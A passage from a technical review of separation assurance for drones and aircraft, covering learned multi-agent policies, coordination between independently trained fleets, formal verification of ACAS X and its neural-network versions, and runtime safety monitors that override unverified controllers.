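Layers also work less well when most traffic flies the same way, because one layer fills up while others stay nearly empty. Ribeiro used machine learning to match each layer's headings to the expected traffic. In simulations, this led to fewer conflicts, fewer losses of separation and faster flights than dividing the headings equally among the layers. Speed limits for aircraft changing layers also reduced losses of separation. Ribeiro notes that these results depend partly on the settings of the simulated airspace.

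One-way corridors also rule out head-on encounters, but they move the conflicts to the places where corridors cross. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) proposes that aircraft take turns at these crossings by adjusting their speed and timing, using rules first designed for Ethernet networks and computer operating systems. Aircraft makers would have to agree on these rules.

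## Can learned policies keep aircraft apart?

Formulas and tables built for two aircraft become less reliable in dense traffic, and the proven rules for larger groups use a lot of airspace, so some researchers let software find its own policy by trial and error in simulated traffic. In several simulations, these policies have come close to eliminating NMACs. But in nearly all these tests, the aircraft flew among copies of themselves or others they had trained with, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when rival companies' drones meet for the first time.

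Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025) give a reason to try learned policies in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, they tested six ways of extending ACAS Xu's two-aircraft table to groups of up to eight. In each simulation, the aircraft started around a circle about 45 km wide and flew towards its centre at 800 km/h. No NMACs occurred with two aircraft, but all six methods had some with larger groups. One method adds up the costs for each intruder, as the official ACAS Xu specification does, according to Roux and colleagues. With more than three aircraft, it soon did worse than choosing turns at random. The toy table showed the same weakness with two intruders.

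Sending every aircraft to one point is an unusually hard test. Roux and colleagues concluded that aircraft should learn to coordinate in groups, but they had not yet trained a policy to do so.

### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, gets a reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that lead to a higher total reward. In the multi-agent version, many aircraft learn at once in the same traffic.

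Each aircraft usually observes its own speed and its distance to the next waypoint, plus the distance, speed and heading of each intruder. Often it can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up, because it has to stay on a fixed route. This restriction makes learning easier but rules out turns and climbs.

The reward tells the software what counts as good flying. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used a typical one for delivery drones. Every 3 seconds, a drone at distance *d* from an intruder receives:

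- −1 if *d* is less than 100 m, which counts as an NMAC and removes both drones from the simulation;
- 0.1 × (−1 + (*d* − 100) / 400) if *d* is between 100 m and 500 m;
- 0 if *d* is more than 500 m.

At 300 m, for example, the reward is −0.05. The drone also loses 0.0001 for each 3-second step in the air and about the same for each change of speed, and gains 0.1 when it arrives.

Each minute of flight lowers this reward by 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, and an NMAC lowers it by 1.1, including the lost bonus for arriving. Ignoring the smaller terms, a policy that maximised the reward would save a minute of flight whenever doing so added less than a 1 in 550 risk of an NMAC. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) notes that a similar policy's safe behaviour comes from its rewards and not from explicit constraints, which is one reason to add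 a runtime monitor that can override the policy.

The number of intruders keeps changing, but a simple neural network needs a fixed number of inputs. Early systems got around this by considering only the nearest few aircraft. Newer ones use attention, in which the network gives each intruder a score for how much it matters and converts the scores into weights:

weight of intruder *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all intruders.

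If three intruders have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then uses these weights to average the information about the intruders, and the result is the same size however many intruders there are. An intruder that will reach a crossing at the same time as the ownship matters more than a nearer one that will already have cleared it, so the nearest intruder can have a lower score.

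Designers usually pool the experience of all the aircraft to train one network. In flight, each aircraft runs its own copy without a controller, using only what it observes. Because every aircraft has the same software, competing designers would have to share the whole program.

### Results with a single shared policy

*Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) treats each airliner as an agent that chooses its own speed. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) adds an attention mechanism. Its simulations had 30 Airbus A320s per episode on crossing routes. Each aircraft could change speed every 12 seconds and had to stay at least 3 nautical miles from the others.

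After 100,000 training episodes, the policy was tested on 200 new episodes in each of three route layouts. On average, at least 29.99 of the 30 aircraft got through without losing separation, compared with 10 to 18 when aircraft changed speed at random. The policy did equally well with 100 aircraft, but they entered at the same rate as before, so the sky was no more crowded. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) later increased training throughput tenfold.

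Brittain and colleagues trained and tested their policy on the same layouts, so it may have relied on features of those routes. Aziz and Wei tried to avoid this in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026). They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and described each intruder by its distance and direction from the ownship instead of its place on a route. They trained the model on about 75 days of simulated traffic, with two routes crossing at random angles, then tested it on three new layouts, one with randomly generated routes.

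| Average per episode | Earlier attention network | Transformer with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs, all layouts | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Time in loss of separation, all layouts | 1,115 s | 678 s |
| Time in loss of separation, random routes | 1,486 s | 1,569 s |

"All layouts" includes the one used for training, and the times are totals over all pairs of aircraft. A bigger network with three layers had 0.037 NMACs per episode, more than the earlier network.

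The policy almost eliminated near mid-air collisions, but aircraft still spent 11 minutes per episode closer together than the required 5 nautical miles, and 26 minutes on random routes. That would be a poor result for tactical deconfliction, which is supposed to prevent losses of separation. Aziz and Wei think part of the problem is that the aircraft could only change speed. They did not test their policy among aircraft that used a different one.

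### Two companies over one suburb

Sharifi and colleagues did mix policies. They simulated two delivery companies, each with ten drones, over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. The drones flew four fixed routes of about 10 km each. At each of two merging points, a route from one company joined a route from the other, and the two combined streams then crossed.

The drones came in two types. The strong type, based on Wing's delivery drone, could fly at 45 m/s and detect other drones up to 1,000 m away. The weak type, based on Amazon's, could fly at 30 m/s and detect others up to 750 m away. Each company had its own network, trained only on its own drones' experience, and neither company had access to the other's. For comparison, some fleets used a hand-written policy that adjusted speed according to the drones ahead, behind and on joining routes.

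The researchers trained each combination for 2,500 episodes, repeated the training five times from different random starting points, and then ran 300 test episodes.

| Company A | Company B | NMACs per episode | Between companies | Average flight time, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drones, rules | Weak drones, rules | 0.77 | 0.25 | 5.9 and 7.1 min |
| Strong drones, learned | Weak drones, learned | 0.22 | 0.15 | 7.2 and 8.9 min |
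| Strong drones, learned | Weak drones, rules | 0.006 | 0.005 | 6.6 and 7.6 min |
| Strong drones, rules | Strong drones, rules | 0.53 | 0.30 | 5.1 and 5.1 min |
| Strong drones, learned | Strong drones, learned | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7.4 and 7.5 min |
| Strong drones, learned | Strong drones, rules | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5.5 and 5.0 min |

With unequal drones, two learned fleets had 71% fewer NMACs than two rule-based fleets. About three quarters of those that remained were between companies. (The published categories add up to 0.20, slightly less than the total.)

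Most of the improvement was between drones of the same company. When both companies had strong drones, learning cut NMACs within a company from 0.23 to 0.04 per episode, but NMACs between companies only fell from 0.30 to 0.26. This is probably because drones from one company share a network, so whatever one learns about giving way, the others learn too. The other company's network kept changing throughout training and may have learned a different way to avoid collisions.

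Part of the improvement may also come from flying more slowly. With equal drones, flights took nearly 50% longer under two learned policies than under two rule-based ones.

The low figure of 0.006 for a learned fleet flying alongside a rule-based one is based on about two NMACs if the 300 test episodes covered all five training runs together, or about nine if each run had its own 300. It also applies only to strong learned drones among weak rule-based ones. When both companies had strong drones, the figure was 0.14. The learned policy had also trained for 2,500 episodes against the same fixed rules it faced in the test, so it had time to adapt to them.

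The rule-based drones benefited too. With unequal drones, near mid-air collisions among company B's own drones fell from 0.26 to 0.001 per episode when company A switched to a learned policy, although B's software did not change. Perhaps A's drones learned to leave more room at the crossing.

### Which company has to wait

Sharifi and colleagues also asked whether these policies treat both companies fairly. They compared average flight times, since the routes were almost equally long, and concluded that the weaker fleet was at a disadvantage. It took 24% longer than the stronger fleet when both used learned policies and 21% longer when both used rules. (The 22.4% in the paper appears to be the average of the two.)

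This is weak evidence of bias, because the weaker drones are slower anyway. At top speed with no other traffic, a strong drone would cover the route in about 3.8 minutes and a weak one in 5.7. With learned policies they took 7.2 and 8.9 minutes, so traffic delayed the two companies' drones by similar amounts, about 3.4 minutes for the strong ones and 3.2 for the weak ones.

Comparing fleets with identical drones and different policies is more informative. The learned fleet took 5.5 minutes and the rule-based fleet took 5.0, or about 8% less. The learned fleet seems to have given way to the rule-based fleet, which couldn't adapt. If this also happens in real traffic, a company could save time by making its drones give way less often and relying on its competitors' drones to avoid them.

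### How often is 0.22 NMACs per episode?

An episode with two learned fleets has 20 flights averaging about 8.1 minutes, or 2.7 flight hours in total. At 0.22 NMACs per episode, the rate is 0.22 / 2.7 ≈ 0.08 NMACs per flight hour, or about one every 12 flight hours. About one flight in 45 had an NMAC.

This rate cannot be compared directly with rates for airliners, for which it would be alarming. The study used its own NMAC threshold of 100 m instead of the one for crewed aircraft, and two small delivery drones can pass 90 m apart without nearly colliding. The simulation also sent 20 drones through the same few points within minutes, whereas an airliner's flight hours include long stretches with no other aircraft nearby. The drones had no flight plans to keep them apart, could not turn or climb, and had no separate collision avoidance system. The rate is useful for comparing policies in this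 scenario, but it does not predict the risk over a real suburb.

### When policies meet for the first time

The two companies' networks were separate, but they trained together in one simulator. Real competitors may not be able to train together, and that could make a large difference.

Suppose a drone from company A and a drone from company B will reach a merging point at the same moment. They stay apart if either one speeds up and the other slows down. Two policies that train together may settle on either solution by chance, so A may learn to go first in one training run and B in another. If A then uses its policy from the first run and B uses its policy from the second, both drones speed up. Each policy has an excellent test record, as do the two head-on drones whose designers chose "right" and "left".

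Researchers call the ability to work with such partners zero-shot coordination. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as cooperating with independently trained partners without prior interaction. Researchers usually test it by training several policies separately and then mixing them.

No one appears to have published such a test between learned policies for aircraft separation. Sharifi and colleagues could have run one with the policies they already had, because they trained each combination five times. Pairing A's policy from each run with B's policy from every other run would give 20 pairs that had not trained together, to compare with the five that had.

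Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, came closer in one respect, because they flew ten drones controlled by a language model among 15 to 20 rule-based drones without training the two together. But they had fine-tuned the model to imitate those same rules, so the test involved little unfamiliar behavior. Even the best version had 1.0 to 1.9 NMACs per episode, depending on the layout, and they ran only ten episodes of each.

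The closest evidence from flight comes from drone racing. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four policies together in simulation. The four drones avoided one another almost perfectly by taking complementary lines around the track. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed on average only about 60% of the race before crashing, because the coordination had depended on which policies were flying the other drones.

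Training against more varied opponents helped. Geles and colleagues trained another policy mostly against its own earlier versions, but drew a quarter of its opponents from a pool of 20 other policies, some of which ignored other drones. In races between four copies, this policy completed about 90% of the course. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it completed 56%.

The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races that mixed policies from five training methods, and this policy completed more of the course than any other. Some of its opponents came from the same training methods as the pool, so they were partly familiar. The policy had not trained against the human champion who raced three drones in four further races. The drones completed 92% of the course on average, and none collided with the human. Racing drones try to win and must fly through the same gates, so these percentages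 do not carry over to delivery traffic.

Research on self-driving cars is more encouraging. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports the kind of test that aviation lacks. The researchers trained five driving policies separately and tested all 25 pairings. Cars succeeded about 88.5% of the time, whether the other cars used the same policy or a different one. The researchers attribute this to a shared starting point. All five policies began as a network that imitated human drivers, and training penalised them for drifting too far from it.

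The policies that had not trained together still shared the same code, rewards and maps, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. When the other cars instead followed recorded human journeys and did not react, the success rate fell. The paper suggests that the policies had learned to merge in ways that relied on the other driver to make room.

Other driving research has found the same dependence. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), cars trained only among copies of themselves relied too heavily on others to cooperate. *CounterPlay* (2026) improved such a policy by returning to situations that had led to failure and trying other driving styles. The improved policy scored 10 points higher than one that had simply continued its original training when the other cars replayed recorded journeys, but only 5.7 points higher when they were cautious cars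 from its own family of policies.

Not every result supports this. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained simulated drones and observers, each with its own network, to chase targets together. The average score was 125 with familiar teammates and 129 when an unfamiliar one joined. But scores varied so much between episodes, with standard deviations of about 150, that the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. Chasing a target also leaves more room for mistakes than avoiding a collision.

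*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes methods that prepare a policy for unfamiliar partners by discouraging arbitrary habits, training with a wide range of partners, or predicting what a partner will do next. Kang and colleagues warn that training with more varied partners often fails to make a policy reliable with new ones.

The driving result suggests another approach for drones, in which regulators could publish a basic policy and require each company to start from it and stay close to it. Companies would have to share less than if they all used identical software, but they would still have to agree on the starting policy. Alternatively, each company could supply a sealed copy of its policy that accepts observations and returns actions, so that competitors could train and test against it without seeing the code. Companies would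 have to repeat this process whenever one of them updated its software.

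## What has been proved about collision avoidance logic?

A proof covers every encounter that fits its assumptions, while simulations, like those of the learned policies, cover only the encounters that researchers run. The most detailed proofs about a real system concern ACAS X, which picks each advisory from a precomputed table of scores. Researchers have proved that most of one version of the table is safe against an intruder that flies straight. They have also shown that a set of neural networks proposed to replace the drone version's table can steer an aircraft into a collision.

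All of this work used development versions or public imitations of ACAS X, so it does not settle whether the equipment on aircraft today is safe.

### The safe region of an advisory

Researchers designed NASA's criterion and the disc rules with proof in mind. ACAS X came out of an optimisation instead, and nobody can prove that it always prevents an NMAC because sometimes no advisory will help, for example when two aircraft are head-on and already too close. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore asked only from which positions and speeds a given advisory is safe. They call this set the advisory's safe region.

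They worked with ACAS X's developers on the version for airliners. Their model is a hybrid system, which means that it combines sudden decisions with continuous motion. The decisions are the advisories, and differential equations describe the motion between them:

*r*′ = −*u*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*.

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and *u* is the speed at which that distance shrinks. *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, *v* is the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, and *a* is the ownship's vertical acceleration.

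In this model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the ownship never turns. After an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min", the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity (8 ft/s²) until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate, and then climbs at least that fast.

A pilot who does only the minimum follows the lowest path that the advisory allows. Let *H*(*t*) be the height that the ownship gains on this path, relative to the intruder, after *t* seconds. Every other compliant path is higher, so the advisory is safe if, at every future time *t*, either

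|*r* − *ut*| > 500 ft or *h* < *H*(*t*) − 100 ft.

In other words, whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 ft below.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height when the advisory comes. The ownship needs 3.1 s to reach 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and climbs 39 ft in that time. It needs another 2.4 s to climb the remaining 61 ft. The advisory is therefore safe if it comes at least 5.6 s before the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

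A slow pilot needs the advisory much earlier. The researchers also modelled a delay, during which the pilot may climb or descend with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity. In the worst case, the pilot starts to dive just before obeying the instruction to climb. With a three-second delay, the advisory then has to come about 17 s ahead.

The team proved the safe regions correct with KeYmaera, a computer proof assistant for hybrid systems. In the model, ACAS X may keep its current advisory or switch to any other whose safe region contains the intruder, and the pilot may fly any path that complies. These steps can repeat any number of times. They proved that if the first advisory is safe, an NMAC will never occur.

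They also proved that the condition above is equivalent to a longer set of inequalities that do not involve future times. A computer can check these with simple arithmetic, without simulating the flight, which made it possible to check the real table.

### Checking 648 billion table points

The researchers used run 13 of ACAS X, a development version that was current in 2015. Its table covers combinations of seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their climb rates and the previous advisory. This gives 648,591,384,375 points. At each one, the researchers looked up the table's advisory and checked whether it was safe. If it wasn't, they checked whether any other advisory would have been. With a three-second pilot delay, they found:

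| Result | Table points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is safe, or no advisory would be | 633,430,949,641 | 97.7% |
| The advisory is not provably safe, but another one is | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |

They call the points in the bottom row counterexamples. With no delay, the share was 2.4%.

The 97.7% includes cases where no advisory could have been safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer paper by the same group (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counted these separately. Under similar assumptions, it found about 11.6 billion such points (1.8%), which leaves roughly 96% where the table's advisory was provably safe.

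The 2.3% also doesn't measure the chance of getting bad advice in flight, because ACAS X's designers spaced the points more closely where the danger is greater, and real encounters are much more common at some points than at others.

### "Do not climb"

In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder, 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 ft every second. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and the pilot obeys immediately.

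| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | Ownship's height if it keeps climbing | Ownship's height if it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 ft | 600 ft | 155 ft |
| 19.4 s | 500 ft | 228 ft | 972 ft | 155 ft |
| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 ft | 1,111 ft | 155 ft |

If the ownship keeps climbing, the two aircraft pass through the same height after 12 s, while they are still well apart horizontally. By the time they meet, the ownship is about 1,000 ft above the intruder. If the pilot instead obeys the advisory, the ownship levels off and the intruder descends toward it. They meet with 66 ft between them, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

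The team inspected the table and found that a major cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. If these two aircraft had been due to meet after 12 s, levelling off would have been right, because it would have left 445 ft between them. ACAS X's developers responded by improving the parts of the system that estimate this timing.

In other counterexamples, the table gave no advisory when it should have. In one, the intruder was 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min. An immediate instruction to descend would have prevented the NMAC.

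### What the comparison leaves out

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably false alarms. The 2015 comparison required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved results for a second kind of region, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still make the encounter safe. They repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, and the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of the table.

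They describe this comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, the aircraft is almost never exactly at a table point, so ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points. An advisory can then have the best blended score even though it is not the best at any of those points. The comparison also assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

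For aircraft with different designers, a more serious gap is that the comparison covers only the table. It omits the penalties that ACAS X adds during flight, including those that coordinate its advice with another equipped aircraft. The intruder in the model has no avoidance system and never reacts, so the results don't show what happens when both aircraft manoeuvre at once.

### An intruder that makes its own decisions

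Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed part of this restriction in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treat the encounter as a hybrid game between the ownship and the intruder, which the ownship wins if there is never a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The intruder can move in any way within a known limit on its acceleration, whether it is helpful, confused or hostile.

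The ownship has to choose its acceleration first, without knowing the intruder's, and the intruder can then change its acceleration any number of times before the ownship responds. This order is deliberately pessimistic, but it fits ACAS X, which tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of gravity. The ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at three eighths of gravity, which is the quarter that ACAS X normally expects plus the intruder's eighth. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction as hard as it can, the gap between them grows as fast as it would if the intruder flew straight, so the old safe regions still apply. Cleaveland and colleagues proved this with a newer version of KeYmaera, for single advisories and advisories that ACAS X corrects later. They also proved a version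 in which the intruder can change how fast the aircraft close horizontally, but only for single advisories.

Independent designers need this kind of guarantee, because the ownship's designer only has to know how hard the other aircraft can accelerate, not how its software works. But the guarantee holds only if the ownship is more agile than the intruder, so it doesn't apply when the two aircraft are identical.

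The strategy may also be hard to fly. In the simplest version, the ownship keeps accelerating at an eighth of gravity even after it reaches its target climb rate, in case the intruder is doing the same. The model doesn't limit climb rate, only acceleration, and 20 s of this acceleration would add about 4,800 ft/min, more than three times the rate in a standard climb advisory. The proof also shows only that a safe reply exists if the advisory is safe. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with ACAS X's table, so they did not establish how often its advisories meet that condition.

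### Replacing the table with 45 neural networks

The tables in ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers proposed replacing them with 45 small neural networks that need only about 3 MB, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Each network covers one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

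These networks approximate an early prototype of the table, and RTCA's design for ACAS Xu uses tables rather than networks. But the networks became one of the most popular tests for software that verifies neural networks, so researchers know far more about them than about most other networks that control vehicles.

Each network has 300 internal units in six layers of 50. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given set of units that output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, too many to check one by one.

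A tool called Reluplex deals with this by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The user states a property, such as "if an intruder approaches from the left, the network advises a strong right turn", and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the chosen range, which no number of simulations could establish.

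Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. Each property concerns a single output, but a flight's safety depends on a long sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them.

One of their own results shows that a sequence of advisories can end in an NMAC even when each is sensible at the moment it appears. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship, so the network advises a descent. The pilot, three seconds behind, is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, and the network now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend.

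### Following every possible flight

To prove that whole flights are safe, Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible situations into small cells. They then:

1. start with every cell in which an encounter could begin;
2. use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in those cells;
3. work out every cell that the aircraft could be in one second later;
4. repeat until either a cell with an NMAC appears or the set of cells stops changing.

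If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC, the system is safe for all future time. If an NMAC appears, the result is inconclusive, because the method sometimes includes situations that could not occur.

The researchers applied this to VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two systems they had built and published themselves. These imitate early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, but no aircraft uses them to avoid collisions.

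Julian and Kochenderfer proved that VerticalCAS avoids every near midair collision (NMAC) with an intruder in level flight. The proof still worked when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but not when it differed by 6 ft/s². With a three-second pilot delay, the proof worked only after they stopped the system from reversing its advice more than once.

HorizontalCAS had much less margin. The proof covered one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and failed if the aircraft's turn rates varied even slightly. After the researchers retrained the networks to give more alerts, the proof held with turn-rate errors of up to 0.2° per second.

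Sensor noise was a bigger problem. When the researchers allowed errors of up to 5% in the intruder's position, the computation took about a hundred times longer and they could not prove safety. In many cells, the networks might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so they could in principle keep switching between the two until the aircraft collided. The method also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, partly because it included impossible moves.

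Clavière and colleagues analysed the 45 ACAS Xu neural networks themselves. They fixed the ownship's speed at 700 ft/s and the intruder's at 600 ft/s, put both aircraft at the same height, and had the intruder fly straight from 8,000 ft away. After 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting positions and headings. The figure was about 75% when the intruder approached diagonally from ahead. They did not establish whether the remaining cases were dangerous or just hard to prove safe.

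### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the same 45 networks at every speed they were meant to handle. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the ownship obeyed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. A failure under these conditions could not be blamed on sensor error, a slow or inexact response, or the intruder's maneuvers.

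They searched backwards from every possible collision, working out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeping only the situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. If they found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

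This usually took less than a minute to produce a real collision. In the most worrying example, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving out of its way. The networks then advise a turn back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Another collision may come from the way the networks receive their data. The direction to the intruder is given as an angle between −180° and 180°, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that jump, a few seconds before the collision, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

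Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the speeds. They managed to prove safety for a fast ownship, but only for the version of the system with rounded inputs. The results for the horizontal systems depend heavily on the speeds covered:

| Study | System | Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | Proved safe |
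| Clavière and colleagues | 45 networks | 700 ft/s | 600 ft/s | Proved safe for 90.3% of starting states |
| Bak and Tran | 45 networks, rounded inputs | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | Proved safe |
| Bak and Tran | 45 networks, rounded inputs | 1,000–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s | Proved safe |
| Bak and Tran | 45 networks | 100–1,200 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s | Collisions found |

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch had about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. In 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

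These collisions occurred with the networks, not with the ACAS Xu that RTCA standardised. Bak and Tran did not test the table itself, so it is unclear which failures come from the compression and which were already in the early prototype.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

The safe regions can be used to check a network without following whole flights. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) call their version of this method VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It starts from an envelope, a proved rule that specifies which actions are safe in each situation but not which one to take. For collision avoidance, they used the regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe.

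The only thing left to prove about the network is that whenever the current advisory is safe, the next one is too. Because the older theorem already covers the aircraft's motion between advisories, a proof of this would guarantee that they stay safe for as long as the encounter lasts, which a sanity check can't do. Tools like Reluplex can handle the proof because it only deals with single outputs.

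The safe regions have curved edges, because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, but the fastest verification tools accept only straight ones. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which divides the problem into pieces, replaces the curves with conservative straight-line approximations, and then checks any apparent failure against the exact curves. A simpler method of dividing the problem could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000.

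They tested VerticalCAS networks against an intruder in level flight, with a separate network for each of eight previous advisories. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, but the six used after an advisory to climb or descend at a given rate were unsafe. In one example, the network switches the ownship's advisory from climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more to descending at the same rate, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

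This result does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe against a level intruder, because the two analyses covered different situations. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only situations that their networks could lead to from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues tested larger networks in every situation where the current advisory was safe, including some that the networks might never lead to. Those extra situations matter if something else can cause them, such as a pilot ignoring an advisory.

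Even the two safe results are narrow. They do not cover moments when the network gives no advisory, and when Teuber and colleagues partially searched cases with climbing and descending intruders, they found failures in those two networks as well. The largest network they verified had 270 units, slightly fewer than each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Every proof described here about ACAS X or its imitations involves a single intruder.

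When a network fails, however, Mosaic can list every region where the network gives unsafe advice. It found between about 5,000 and 49,000 such regions in each of the six unsafe networks. A designer could use the list to retrain the network, or to decide when a simpler backup controller should take over.

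## Can a simple monitor make an unverified policy safe?

A designer who can't prove that a learned policy is safe can add simpler software that overrides it in time to prevent an accident. The US Air Force already protects pilots this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 s. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case. Another aircraft is much harder to avoid than the ground because it moves.

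### The Simplex loop

Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture, a name that dates from 1998. It works in a loop:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out where the aircraft could be by the next check if it takes that action.
3. If all those states are in a "safe set", the aircraft carries out the action.
4. If not, a simpler fallback controller takes over.
5. The monitor returns control to the policy once there is enough margin.

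A state is in the safe set only if the fallback can keep the aircraft safe from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, two drones that are 60 m apart and closing at 30 m/s still have the required 50 m of separation, but they can't stop in time to keep it.

Designers have to prove three things:

- **The fallback:** if it starts in the safe set, it keeps the aircraft there.
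- **The monitor:** it never accepts an action that could take the aircraft out of the safe set before the next check, even with sensor errors.
- **The moment of switching:** there is always enough time to detect the problem, switch controllers and begin the manoeuvre.

An aircraft that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, whatever the policy proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't get harder as the policy gets more complex, and that designers don't have to repeat it when they change the policy.

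*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during the flight can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### The head-on drones, one second apart

The two drones from the earlier example are again flying head-on, each with a top speed of 15 m/s. A's learned policy keeps outputting "hold speed". The fallback is to brake at 3 m/s², and A's monitor is designed on the assumption that B will brake equally hard at the same moment.

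If two vehicles close at speed *c* and each brakes at *a*, they cover *c*² / 4*a* between them before they stop. For the drones this is 30² / 12 = 75 m, so they have to start braking at least 125 m apart. The monitor checks once a second:

| Time from 1,000 m | Distance now | Distance after one more second at this speed | Final gap if they brake then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 s | 160 m | 130 m | 55 m | Accept "hold speed" |
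| 29 s | 130 m | 100 m | 25 m | Reject it and brake now |

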